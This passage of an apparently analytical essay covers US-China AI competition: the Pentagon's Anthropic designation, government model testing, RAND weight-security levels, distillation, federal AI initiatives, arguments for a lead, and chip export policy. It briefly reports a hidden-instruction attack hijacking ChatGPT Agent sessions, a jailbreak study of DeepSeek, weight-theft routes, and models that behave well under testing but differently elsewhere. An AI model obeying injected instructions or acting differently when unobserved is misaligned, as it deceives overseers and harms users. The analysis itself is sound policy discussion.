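The majority stretched the idea of manipulation a long way. The government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude Gov after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. The same is true of almost any company that sells AI models. Anthropic differed because it had said in advance what it would refuse. The department's claim of urgency also looks weaker because the military used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed, as CNBC reported. But that use also shows how much the military had come to depend on a supplier whose terms it could not control.

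On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The designation remains in effect in the meantime.

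### Testing models before release

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests frontier models for the US government. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. He also asked it to look for back doors and foreign influence in rivals' models.

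No statute lets CAISI demand a model or delay a release, so it relies on voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, promising access to major new models before and after launch.

The tests have nevertheless changed products. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with hidden instructions to the agent could take control of the session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

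CAISI's September 2025 study of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, served a more political purpose. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. That result suited a government that wants other countries to buy American AI. But DeepSeek publishes its weights, so sceptics can run the same test.

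Some testing needs the state because a company cannot write a good test without knowing which facts about a warhead are dangerous, and that information is classified. Anthropic therefore developed a filter for nuclear questions with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads. Michael has also treated Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding software vulnerabilities, as a matter for the whole government. He called it "a separate national security moment" in May 2026, two months after his department blacklisted the company.

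### Guarding the weights

A trained model's parameters, or weights, are stored in a file. Anyone who copies it gets the result of an expensive training run without needing the chips that produced it. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts therefore expect espionage to make any national lead in AI short-lived.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, defines five security levels. Each describes the strongest attacker a developer at that level should be able to stop.

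| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate or disloyal employee | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operation by a leading state agency | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operation by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

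Limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold a model makes its weights slower to steal over the network, especially if the model is large. A model with a trillion 8-bit parameters takes up a terabyte. Copying it would take nearly twelve days at one megabyte a second and more than three years at ten kilobytes a second. But such limits interfere with serving customers, and they don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk. RAND identified 38 distinct ways to steal weights, including bribery and break-ins. It concluded that security level 5 was not achievable at the time and would require help from the national security community.

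In the best-known prosecution, a San Francisco jury in January 2026 convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied files on Google's AI chips and supercomputers, not model weights, while working with companies in China.

In a case from October 2026, the FBI arrested a Saudi engineer at OpenAI after staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had taken weights, source code or customer data (Times of Israel, *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room*). Attorney General Todd Blanche spoke of a serious threat to national security, but prosecutors have not charged the man with foreign espionage, and the government has not said whether he acted for anyone else (Washington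 Post, relayed by Slashdot in *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies*, 2026). The case has less to do with China than some early reactions suggested. Three weeks later, the Justice Department set up a task force against foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who tamper with or misuse American AI (Engadget, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*).

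A rival can also copy much of a model's skill without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had done this to Claude, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. These figures need outside confirmation because they come from Anthropic's own logs and the company favours strict chip controls. OpenAI has made similar accusations against DeepSeek.

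China's government calls such charges groundless and says that it protects intellectual property. When DeepSeek's researchers published their R1 model in *Nature* in 2025, they denied that it had learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but conceded that the web pages used to train its base model may have contained text written by other AI systems. The charges and the denial could both be true if they refer to different stages of training.

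### Attempts to direct development

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program". It proposed that Congress give the executive branch long-term contracting authority and money for AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also proposed that the defence secretary give AI supplies the military's highest priority rating, which would require suppliers to fill those orders first. Congress did not set up the programme. In its 2025 report, the commission instead proposed a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030.

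President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The order requires the Department of Energy to combine its national laboratories' computers and scientific data into one platform and to use AI on problems in fields such as fusion, materials and biotechnology, but it does not assign anyone to build AGI. The department has 270 days to demonstrate the platform on at least one of these problems. The order's deadlines bind the department, while companies take part by agreement.

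Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord of 29 September 2026. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of all this work. The signatories specifically promise to ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces most of the text, which adds that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law later.

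Nothing in the accord is enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own auditor and decide what the audit covers.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* lists its leaders: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Michael from the Pentagon; Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The force adopted its charter on 15 October and has until 12 February 2027 to report. It has asked the president's science advisers for a study of AI risk that will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models.

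The Super Intelligence Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents, but the force's first meeting did not cover new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. For now, the government can back the warning only with its power as a customer and its existing legal powers. The force's charter does propose to examine whether developers should be legally required to report breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards, as Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objects that the force lacks a lasting strategy backed by the authority of Congress.

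### China's counterparts

Chinese developers are less able to refuse their government. The 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. Xi Jinping also raised military-civil fusion to a national strategy in the 2010s. Under this policy, the state tries to move technology, money and skilled people between civilian industry and the armed forces. American officials cite the policy as a reason to treat almost any Chinese technology company as a possible military supplier.

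The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University studied 2,857 AI-related contract notices that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies and research institutes were the leading suppliers, but universities and many smaller private firms also won contracts. This is much like the Pentagon's buying by tender, and it does not show that the army directs China's leading model developers. The army may not need to direct them, because DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models, which military engineers can run and modify without asking the companies. A dispute over terms of use like Anthropic's is therefore very unlikely.

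China also makes some testing compulsory. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator if their services could influence public opinion. Much of the assessment concerns political content.

The state also tries to limit researchers' travel. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and scientists to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had been required to hand in their passports. Such limits protect knowledge that researchers carry in their heads, which firewalls cannot do, but they also cut the informal contacts through which researchers in the two countries learn about each other's safety work.

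### What state involvement may do to safety

The case for closer involvement is strongest on security. No private company can be expected to hold off a thousand professional spies on its own, and people who steal a model may remove its safeguards. Agencies also know things about weapons that developers cannot lawfully find out. If the government required developers to report incidents, officials would have a view of the whole industry that no single company has.

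Military buyers share some aims with safety researchers. A commander wants a system that does what he intends and does not fail in unfamiliar conditions, which is close to what researchers mean by alignment. But the safety of a model that carries out every lawful order depends on the orders and the law. The September ruling gives developers that want defence business a reason to remove refusals from their models, or at least to keep quiet about them. This applies even to sensible refusals, because the court considered whether the department's fear was reasonable, not whether Anthropic's limits were wise.

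Secrecy also makes it harder to detect and report problems with AI models. Academics can probe the public version of Claude and publish what they find, but they cannot examine a version on a classified network. If that version misbehaves, the people who know may be forbidden to say so. Tight security inside a company has a similar effect, because fewer employees see the most advanced models and could raise an alarm.

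These problems are easier to avoid when an agency protects or tests models than when it buys them. An agency can help protect weights, or test a model for knowledge of nerve agents, without having any say over what the model will refuse to do for the military. The Super Intelligence Force combines these roles. Michael, who publicly defends the ban on Anthropic, is also in charge of building the system through which Anthropic and its competitors are to report their failures to the government.

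## The case for keeping a lead over China

Chip controls cost American companies sales and irritate allied governments, so they are worth having only if a lead over China is very valuable. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest argument for the value of that lead in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his long essay *Situational Awareness*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued for a lead in several essays since October 2024, and the Trump administration did so in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. All three want the United States to be first, but they disagree about who should build AGI and what the lead is for.

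### Why being first might matter so much

The argument starts from the possibility that AGI is close. Aschenbrenner expected it around 2027 and superintelligence by 2030. In January 2025 Amodei thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. A year later he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that it might be only one or two years away but could also take considerably longer. The argument can hold even if these dates are somewhat wrong, because factories, power stations and export controls take years to have much effect. A government that waited for certainty about AGI would therefore act too late.

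Aschenbrenner's main evidence that AGI would bring military power is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and its forces were dug in and roughly equal in number to the American-led coalition's. But the coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's and won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 troops and 31 tanks, and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks. Aschenbrenner reasons that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists that could do decades of military research in a few years. A lead of one to three years in AI could then become a lead in weapons as large as the coalition's. He thinks the leader might even be able to find and destroy a rival's nuclear submarines and mobile missiles.

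The comparison leaves out that the coalition had spent those decades building its weapons and training people to use them. Aschenbrenner answers that robots would automate the factories too, so production would speed up along with research. Much of the disagreement about decisive advantage is over whether that is plausible.

Aschenbrenner also fears what a dictator would do at home. Past dictators needed soldiers and police officers, who could refuse orders or join a coup. A ruler with an obedient robot army and AI that checked every citizen for disloyalty would need neither, and might never lose power. Aschenbrenner writes that he wants a world that can still correct its mistakes because he does not know what the right values are, so his argument does not rest on confidence that American values are correct. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) quotes him saying in an interview that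 what is at stake is "whether liberal democracy survives, whether the CCP survives".

In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argues that even if the US and China had equally good AI, China could probably direct more talent, money and attention to its military uses. China also has a very large industrial base to turn the results into weapons. On this view, parity in AI would eventually lead to Chinese dominance.

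### Why Amodei concentrates on chips

Amodei expected AI at this level to require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. American companies would certainly have the chips, and if China got them too, the world would be "bipolar", with two powers using AI to make very rapid advances. If China did not, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time. Because AI can help build better AI, they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. Amodei concluded that well-enforced export controls were the most important factor in which outcome occurred, since China's own chips would not be competitive soon.

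He was not worried that smuggling would defeat the controls. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia chips, worth around $1 billion, and he thought smugglers could hide a trade of that size but could hardly hide one of $10 billion or $100 billion. His view now looks too optimistic. At $20,000 each, the 660,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling would be worth about $13 billion, or somewhat less if many were newer chips that deliver more computing per dollar.

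ChinaTalk estimates that China already has the equivalent of millions of H100s. But American companies have several times as many, and frontier projects have grown larger, so the ratio between the two countries' computing power matters more than whether China passes any fixed number.

Aschenbrenner had less confidence in chips as an American advantage. In 2024 he judged that China could make good enough AI chips on an older process, at perhaps two or three times Nvidia's cost for the same performance. He expected electricity to limit the largest projects, and noted that in a decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. He thought the more important American advantage was in algorithms, and that this lead might soon be worth as much as a data centre ten or even a hundred times bigger. A spy could steal it, and some of the key ideas could be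 explained in an hour's phone call. His first demand is therefore for much tighter security at the laboratories, whereas Amodei's is for stricter chip controls.

### Who should hold the lead

Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would take charge of AGI by 2027 or 2028, and argued that it should. *IV. The Project*, a later chapter of the same essay, describes a joint venture between the leading AI companies, the cloud providers and the state. The companies would work with the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work with the Pentagon, and the core team of a few hundred researchers would work in a secure location. His main reasons are that no company could keep out Chinese intelligence on its own, and that no company head should command what might be the most powerful weapon in the world.

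Allies would join under something like the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb. Britain would bring Google DeepMind's researchers, and Japan and South Korea would bring their parts of the chip supply chain. Other countries, including non-democracies, would get a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that the allies would not use superintelligence to attack them. In return, these countries would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules.

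China would get its offer only once it was clear that the United States would win, because Aschenbrenner thinks an earlier treaty would be too easy to break. He argues that arms control worked in the 1980s because each side kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a state could win the race by cheating for a few months.

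Amodei also wants a coalition of democracies, but he does not ask for a government takeover. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, his October 2024 essay, he proposed that the coalition secure its chip supply, build quickly and deny adversaries chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI for military superiority and offer AI's benefits to a growing number of countries that supported the coalition. Eventually, adversaries would be better off accepting the offer than continuing to compete. He called this strategy an "entente", a term he took from RAND. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and prominent opponent of the strategy, writes in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that some supporters privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China".

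Amodei says he wants to stop China from gaining military dominance, but that its people should still enjoy the scientific and medical benefits of AI. He has become blunter about chips. At Davos in January 2026, weeks after Trump approved sales of the H200, he likened selling China AI chips to "selling nuclear weapons" to North Korea (Harvey 2026, *Anthropic CEO*).

The AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, has a simpler aim, which is for the United States to have the largest AI ecosystem. It argues that the country that does will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. It calls for fewer regulations, faster permits for data centres and power plants, and exports of American AI to allies. It also supports enforcing chip controls more strongly and researching how to understand and control AI systems, but it doesn't propose slowing development at any point.

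David Sacks, Trump's chief adviser on AI in 2025, said that China will take advantage and win if Americans "hobble ourselves with unnecessary regulations". *Beyond human control* (2025) quotes him in describing how the fear of losing to China had come to define the administration's approach. Sacks argues that a country keeps its lead by developing AI faster, whereas Aschenbrenner and Amodei value a lead largely because it would let the country slow down when it needed to.

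### The lead as a safety margin

Aschenbrenner accepts that superintelligence could escape human control, and he treats this as a reason to be well ahead, because a developer with a large lead can stop and investigate worrying test results, while one that is level with a rival has to keep going. Amodei made much the same point to ChinaTalk in February 2025. He said that supporting export controls does not really conflict with worrying about a race, since nothing would stop evenly matched rivals from pushing on.

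The size of the margin is easy to work out. If a rival needs *L* months to reach the leader's present position, and theft or imitation saves it *T* of those months, then the longest delay the leader can afford is:

delay ≤ *L* − *T*

With a 12-month lead and no theft, the leader could stop for 12 months, or work at half speed for 24, before its rival caught up. If spies saved the rival nine months, the leader could stop for only three. Aschenbrenner imagines a six-month delay in the middle of an intelligence explosion. A country that started two years ahead would still lead by 18 months afterwards, but one that started two months ahead would end up four months behind.

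The size of the lead therefore matters. In January 2025 Amodei estimated that DeepSeek's latest model was close to American models seven to ten months older. With that lead, a six-month delay would leave the United States one to four months ahead. Aschenbrenner also wants a clear lead so that the United States can bargain with China, but a government that used most of its lead for safety would have little left to bargain with.

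A developer with less compute can often catch up by waiting, and chip controls can lengthen that wait. Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year. If all of that decline came from needing less compute, and the follower learned of each improvement at once, a developer with a quarter of the leader's compute could match the leader's present model in a year. If the follower's compute also grew 2.5-fold a year, as the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide has, it would need only about seven months. Holding its compute flat would add about five months to the lead.

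A lead in compute also keeps some of its value if a rival steals the leader's model weights. A country with a seventh of the leader's chips could run only about a seventh as many copies of the stolen model. Aschenbrenner still considers theft the greatest danger to the plan, because the thief could use the model for its own AI research and take fewer precautions.

To use its lead for safety, a government would first need to know how large the lead was, which requires good intelligence about Chinese laboratories as well as its own. It would also need power over all the leading developers at home, since a company that slowed down alone would fall behind the others. The extra time would also have to be useful, and it helps most if researchers already have some idea of what to look for. Amodei notes that models sometimes behave well in testing and differently elsewhere, so researchers might spend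 six months on a model and still miss the fault.

Aschenbrenner describes how hard it could be to decide whether to delay the next training run by three months. Officials are considering the delay, and the alignment measurements look ambiguous. Then intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the weights and begun its own intelligence explosion. If the reports are right, the lead that would have allowed a delay is gone, but if they are wrong, the government may abandon a delay it needed and had time for.

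### Objections and replies

Rendall and colleagues doubt that the leader would slow down. They point out that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would want a safety regime, whereas the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. Aschenbrenner replies that private companies are even less likely to slow down, because they compete with one another, and that a single chain of command could at least decide to do so. He admits he is not confident that a government project would be competent. Amodei, who in September 2026 called on the whole industry to pace its progress, would use chip controls to give democracies a few extra years and common rules to restrain their companies in the meantime.

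Both replies depend on institutions that do not exist yet. The companies have not merged, and the White House accord does not require any of them to stop. The objection therefore succeeds against the Action Plan, which offers no way to turn a lead into caution. It shows, against Aschenbrenner and Amodei, that a lead makes caution possible but does not cause it.

Another danger is that an American monopoly on superintelligence could produce a dictator in America, as Rendall and colleagues also argue. Aschenbrenner answers that private control would be worse, because the head of a company with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, while the state at least has courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders. He suggests that the Senate confirm the project's senior officials, and he expects allies to be a further check.

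This reply is hard to reconcile with his own fears about China. He expects AI to free a dictator from depending on people who might disobey. An American president with the same technology would not have to depend on generals who might refuse illegal orders.

Amodei's answer is to restrict how democracies use AI. His central rule, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, is that they should use it only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. The Decoder reports that he would allow them to use AI to weaken autocracies from the inside, but is more cautious about autonomous weapons because they could leave too few "fingers on the button". The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after the company insisted on such limits, so a supplier's terms are currently a weak safeguard.

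The plan also requires China not to act while the United States pulls ahead. Rendall and colleagues say Aschenbrenner seems to assume that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and could then intimidate China into accepting its terms or disarm it with acceptable losses. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique from July 2024, argues that his account makes the dangerous world it describes more likely by encouraging governments to treat AI as a matter of national defence.

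Aschenbrenner writes that states would have a strong incentive to disable a rival's data centres before the rival pulled irreversibly ahead, and he wants the government to defend American sites against sabotage and military attack. He would offer China a deal partly to remove that incentive. Beijing would get a guarantee of non-interference and a share of the benefits, and would have no hope of winning if it refused.

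But the promise would be harder to believe because the United States would make it just as China was losing the power to punish it for breaking its word. If Chinese leaders expected this, they would have reason to act earlier, while they still could. An earlier offer, with some means for China to enforce it, would be more credible, but the United States would have to give up part of the advantage the plan is meant to secure.

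## The case for selling chips and spreading American technology

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, also wants the United States to win in AI, but he measures winning by how much of the world builds on American technology. He argues that if a country refuses to sell, its customers go to a rival, whose products may then become the standard. Huang made this case to House committee leaders on 1 December 2026, in a statement that CBS News published in full in *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*. He compared AI data centres to 5G mobile networks, which many countries built with equipment bought from Huawei.

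The Trump administration adopted much of this thinking in 2025. An executive order that July set up a programme to export the American AI "stack" of chips, software, models and cloud services as a package. The Internet Governance Project (2026), an academic group critical of chip controls, describes the order as a shift from restricting exports to dominating the market. David Sacks told Bloomberg Television that the administration wanted the largest possible market share for American technology. According to 陳, in *白宮科技顧問：在AI晶片領域 美國最多只領先中國2年*, he thought it reasonable to keep the most advanced chips from China but self-defeating to restrict sales to friendly countries.

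Many of the people who make this argument have money at stake. Huang has valued China's AI market at $50 billion a year. Nvidia earns much of its revenue from a few very large American customers, and ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* suggests that fear of depending on them pushed the company towards Asia. The New York Times counted more than 400 AI-related investments that Sacks, a venture capitalist, kept while in office, though he denies any conflict of interest. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Trump apparently owns tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia stock and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family seems to hold some too (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang testified that he did not know of Trump's stake.

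Paul Triolo, who spent about 25 years in the US government, has written the most detailed critique of the controls. He is now a partner at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, a consultancy that advises companies on China and technology policy.

### How sales would preserve the lead

The first argument for selling chips to China is that the sales would fund American research. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia spent $12.9 billion on research out of revenue of $130.5 billion, or about 10%. At that ratio, $50 billion of Chinese sales would pay for another $5 billion of research a year. But Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in its latest quarter, when China contributed little, according to IBTimes Australia's *Jensen Huang's Nvidia Exit Could Hand China's AI Chip Market to Huawei*. As long as memory and factory time are scarce, Nvidia can also find other buyers for most of the chips that China doesn't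 get.

The research argument is stronger for the American companies that make chip-factory equipment. China accounted for more than a third of sales at Applied Materials and Lam Research in 2024, and few customers elsewhere could replace those sales. A 2024 study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, cited in Triolo's *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, found that export controls impose significant costs on the American firms whose technology they are meant to protect.

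Software would keep Chinese customers loyal to Nvidia. Its platform, CUDA, lets programmers run general calculations on its graphics chips. CUDA includes routines for the most common operations in AI models, such as multiplying large tables of numbers and passing results among thousands of chips. These routines rely on details of Nvidia's hardware, so they don't run on Huawei processors. A team that switches to Huawei has to use its equivalent, CANN, rewrite any code it had tuned by hand, and check that its models still train properly. Dossier's *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry*, a commentary hostile to the controls, adds the cost of retraining engineers.

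Popular programming tools let developers write most of a model's code without tailoring it to a particular chip, so it is much easier to move a finished model to Huawei hardware than to train a large new one there. Singh reports that DeepSeek plans to use Huawei's Ascend 950 as the main platform for training its next model in 2027, while other large Chinese companies still rely heavily on CUDA for training.

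Huang often points out that nearly half the world's AI developers are in China. When they write for CUDA, their improvements make Nvidia's chips more useful everywhere. If they had to write for CANN instead, they would be fixing the faults that make Huawei's chips hard to sell abroad.

A ban would also remove Huawei's strongest competitor in China. Chinese companies that would rather buy from Nvidia would have to order from Huawei. Those orders would give Huawei revenue, customer feedback, and practice in building large systems. Triolo likewise argues that every Chinese chip plant that cannot buy American machines becomes an "incubator" for Chinese toolmakers, especially in memory, which is easier to make than processors. Sacks expected Huawei to begin exporting AI chips soon and thought Chinese chip designs were only one and a half to two years behind.

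### Selling the old and keeping the new

Advocates of selling chips to China still favor some limits. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the United States should sell China its fourth-best chip, enough to get developers "addicted" to American technology. Huang says that Americans should get the best chips first and more of them than any other country. In December 2025 he said that China would not accept degraded chips, so Nvidia should offer it "the most competitive chips we can", according to AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans as Debate over Intensifying AI Race Rages* (2025).

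Triolo would turn the idea into a sliding scale, with officials restricting only the latest generation of chips and regularly raising the threshold as the industry advances. He suggests setting the threshold at Rubin, the generation after Nvidia's current Blackwell chips, or at Feynman, which is due in 2028. Exporters would know the rule in advance, and inspectors could stop chasing smuggled chips that are several years old.

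In November 2026 Trump talked about Blackwell in much the same way. In an interview reported in The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future*, he imagined himself saying in two or three years, "You can now sell Blackwells because they'll have something else." A few days later he added that China would have its own version by then, as he thinks it already does of the H200, according to Prime's *Трамп допустил продажу Китаю чипов Nvidia Blackwell после их устареения* (2026). At the end of the month, when reporters asked whether China should have access to Blackwell, he said no, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. This is consistent with his earlier remarks if he meant that China should not have access now.

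Trump's timetable for Blackwell chips is much slower than the one for the H200, which had been shipping for less than two years when he approved it. Blackwell chips began shipping in late 2024 and would be four or five years old when approved. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so the decision may fall to his successor.

An age limit also restricts the quality of chips but not their number. By the official measure, a B200, a Blackwell chip, does about 2.3 times as much work as an H200. A buyer with enough electricity could make up the difference by using 2.3 times as many H200s. A sliding scale therefore protects a lead in computing power only if it is combined with a limit on quantity, such as the rule limiting China to half as much of a product as American buyers receive.

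### The Gulf agreements

The clearest example of the policy is in the Gulf. In May 2025 Trump and the president of the United Arab Emirates announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. Five gigawatts would run about 4.5 million H100-equivalents at the efficiency of OpenAI's 2025 fleet, well above ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million for all of China. The Emirati technology company G42 is building the campus, and American companies will run much of it. The first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, is for OpenAI and its partners, with 200 megawatts due in 2026.

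Reuters reported at the time that the Emirates could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year under a preliminary agreement. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies. The Emirates promised to align its security rules with American ones, prevent diversion, and finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home. The same week, Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, Humain, announced that it would buy several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years, starting with 18,000.

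These were ceilings and plans, and every shipment still needed a licence. By November 2025 the position was much more modest:

| Buyer | Chips | Approximate H100-equivalents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| All buyers in the Emirates | Up to 500,000 a year | 1.1 million a year | Preliminary agreement |
| G42 | Up to 35,000 GB300s (Blackwell) | 80,000 | Licensed |
| Humain | Up to 35,000 GB300s (Blackwell) | 80,000 | Licensed |
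| Microsoft in the Emirates | Equivalent of 60,400 A100s | 19,000 | Licensed |
| Microsoft in the Emirates | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s | 7,000 | Installed |

The chips Microsoft had obtained under Biden-era licences and installed came to less than a quarter of what the 10²⁶-operation training run in the first section needs. The G42 and Humain licences would each cover enough chips for more than two such runs at once. The Commerce Department made both licences conditional on strict security and reporting requirements.

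Sacks dismissed the fear of diversion by pointing out that AI servers come in racks that weigh two tons, so an inspector can count them. A count would reveal a missing rack, but not who is using the others over the internet. *America's Technology Siege Is Working*, a reply to Triolo published by the Asia Society, argues that chips should be able to report their own location, because Washington could safely relax its rules for the Gulf if it could confirm that chips sent to Abu Dhabi had not gone on to Shenzhen.

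Even chips that stay in the country that bought them may be used for aims that Washington does not share. G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirates' national security adviser. The company used to work closely with Huawei and sold its Chinese investments under American pressure before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. This supports the case for selling, since G42 moved away from China to get American technology. But G42 gave in to that pressure before it had the chips. Once a government has many chips on its own soil, it can bargain with both the United States and China, and it might use the chips for surveillance at home. The Emirati sites are also within range of Iranian missiles.

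The Gulf deals involve their own conflict of interest. Two weeks before the Abu Dhabi announcement, an investment fund that Tahnoon also chairs agreed to use a digital currency issued by the Trump family's company in a $2 billion deal. The White House denied any connection.

AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* proposes renting foreign customers computing power in American data centres instead of selling them chips. The customers would still use American technology, and Washington could cut off any who misused it, which it cannot do once they own the chips. But governments that want to control their own computing power would probably refuse.

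### The reply from supporters of controls

Supporters of controls answer that China wanted its own chip industry long before the ban. According to the Asia Society reply, the drive for self-sufficiency dates to 2014, and China has since spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, wrote in January 2026 that China cannot be made "addicted" because it will build its own industry "one way or another". Meanwhile, he argued, American chips would only give China a boost (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026).

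Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than two million H200s for 2026 (Esposito and Sergi, 2026, *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*). An H200 counts as one H100 by the official measure, so delivering all of them would have raised China's total computing power, as estimated by ChinaTalk, by about 70%. The Asia Society reply adds that Nvidia's chips contain memory and packaging that Chinese factories cannot yet supply in quantity, and that sales to China could free Huawei's chips for export. If that happened, selling to China would create the foreign competition that Sacks wants to prevent.

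Chip sales also do not benefit every American company. Chips sold to Alibaba help Nvidia, but they also help Alibaba's models compete with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The Asia Society reply notes that Zhipu, a Chinese developer, had to cut new sign-ups for its coding service to a fifth of the earlier number because its servers could not keep up with demand. Older chips are good enough to relieve that kind of shortage.

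Critics also object on military grounds. Gregory Allen, who worked on AI weapons at the Pentagon, says that billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's advanced chips have reached China and that some are at military research organisations (NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026)). Triolo replies that no army has yet gained a decisive new capability from an advanced generative model, and that licensed H200s would go to private companies for mostly civilian work. His second point is weak, because the Chinese army can use models that those companies publish.

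### What would favour each side

The case for selling chips depends largely on whether American chips replace Huawei chips in China or add to them. If Huawei already sells everything it can make, each American chip sold adds one to China's total. The sale takes business from Huawei only if Huawei has spare capacity and too few orders. Epoch AI found that memory limits Huawei's output in 2026, which for now supports the argument for controls. Unsold Ascend chips, or Huawei factories idle for lack of orders, would support Huang's argument.

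Beijing's behaviour fits both accounts. Nvidia told investors in August 2026 that the Chinese government had restricted purchases of some H200s that Washington had licensed, and in November Nvidia stopped shipping them. Supporters of controls can cite this as proof that China will not let itself become dependent. But Beijing had little reason to restrict the purchases unless it thought the chips would hurt Chinese chipmakers, as Huang has been saying.

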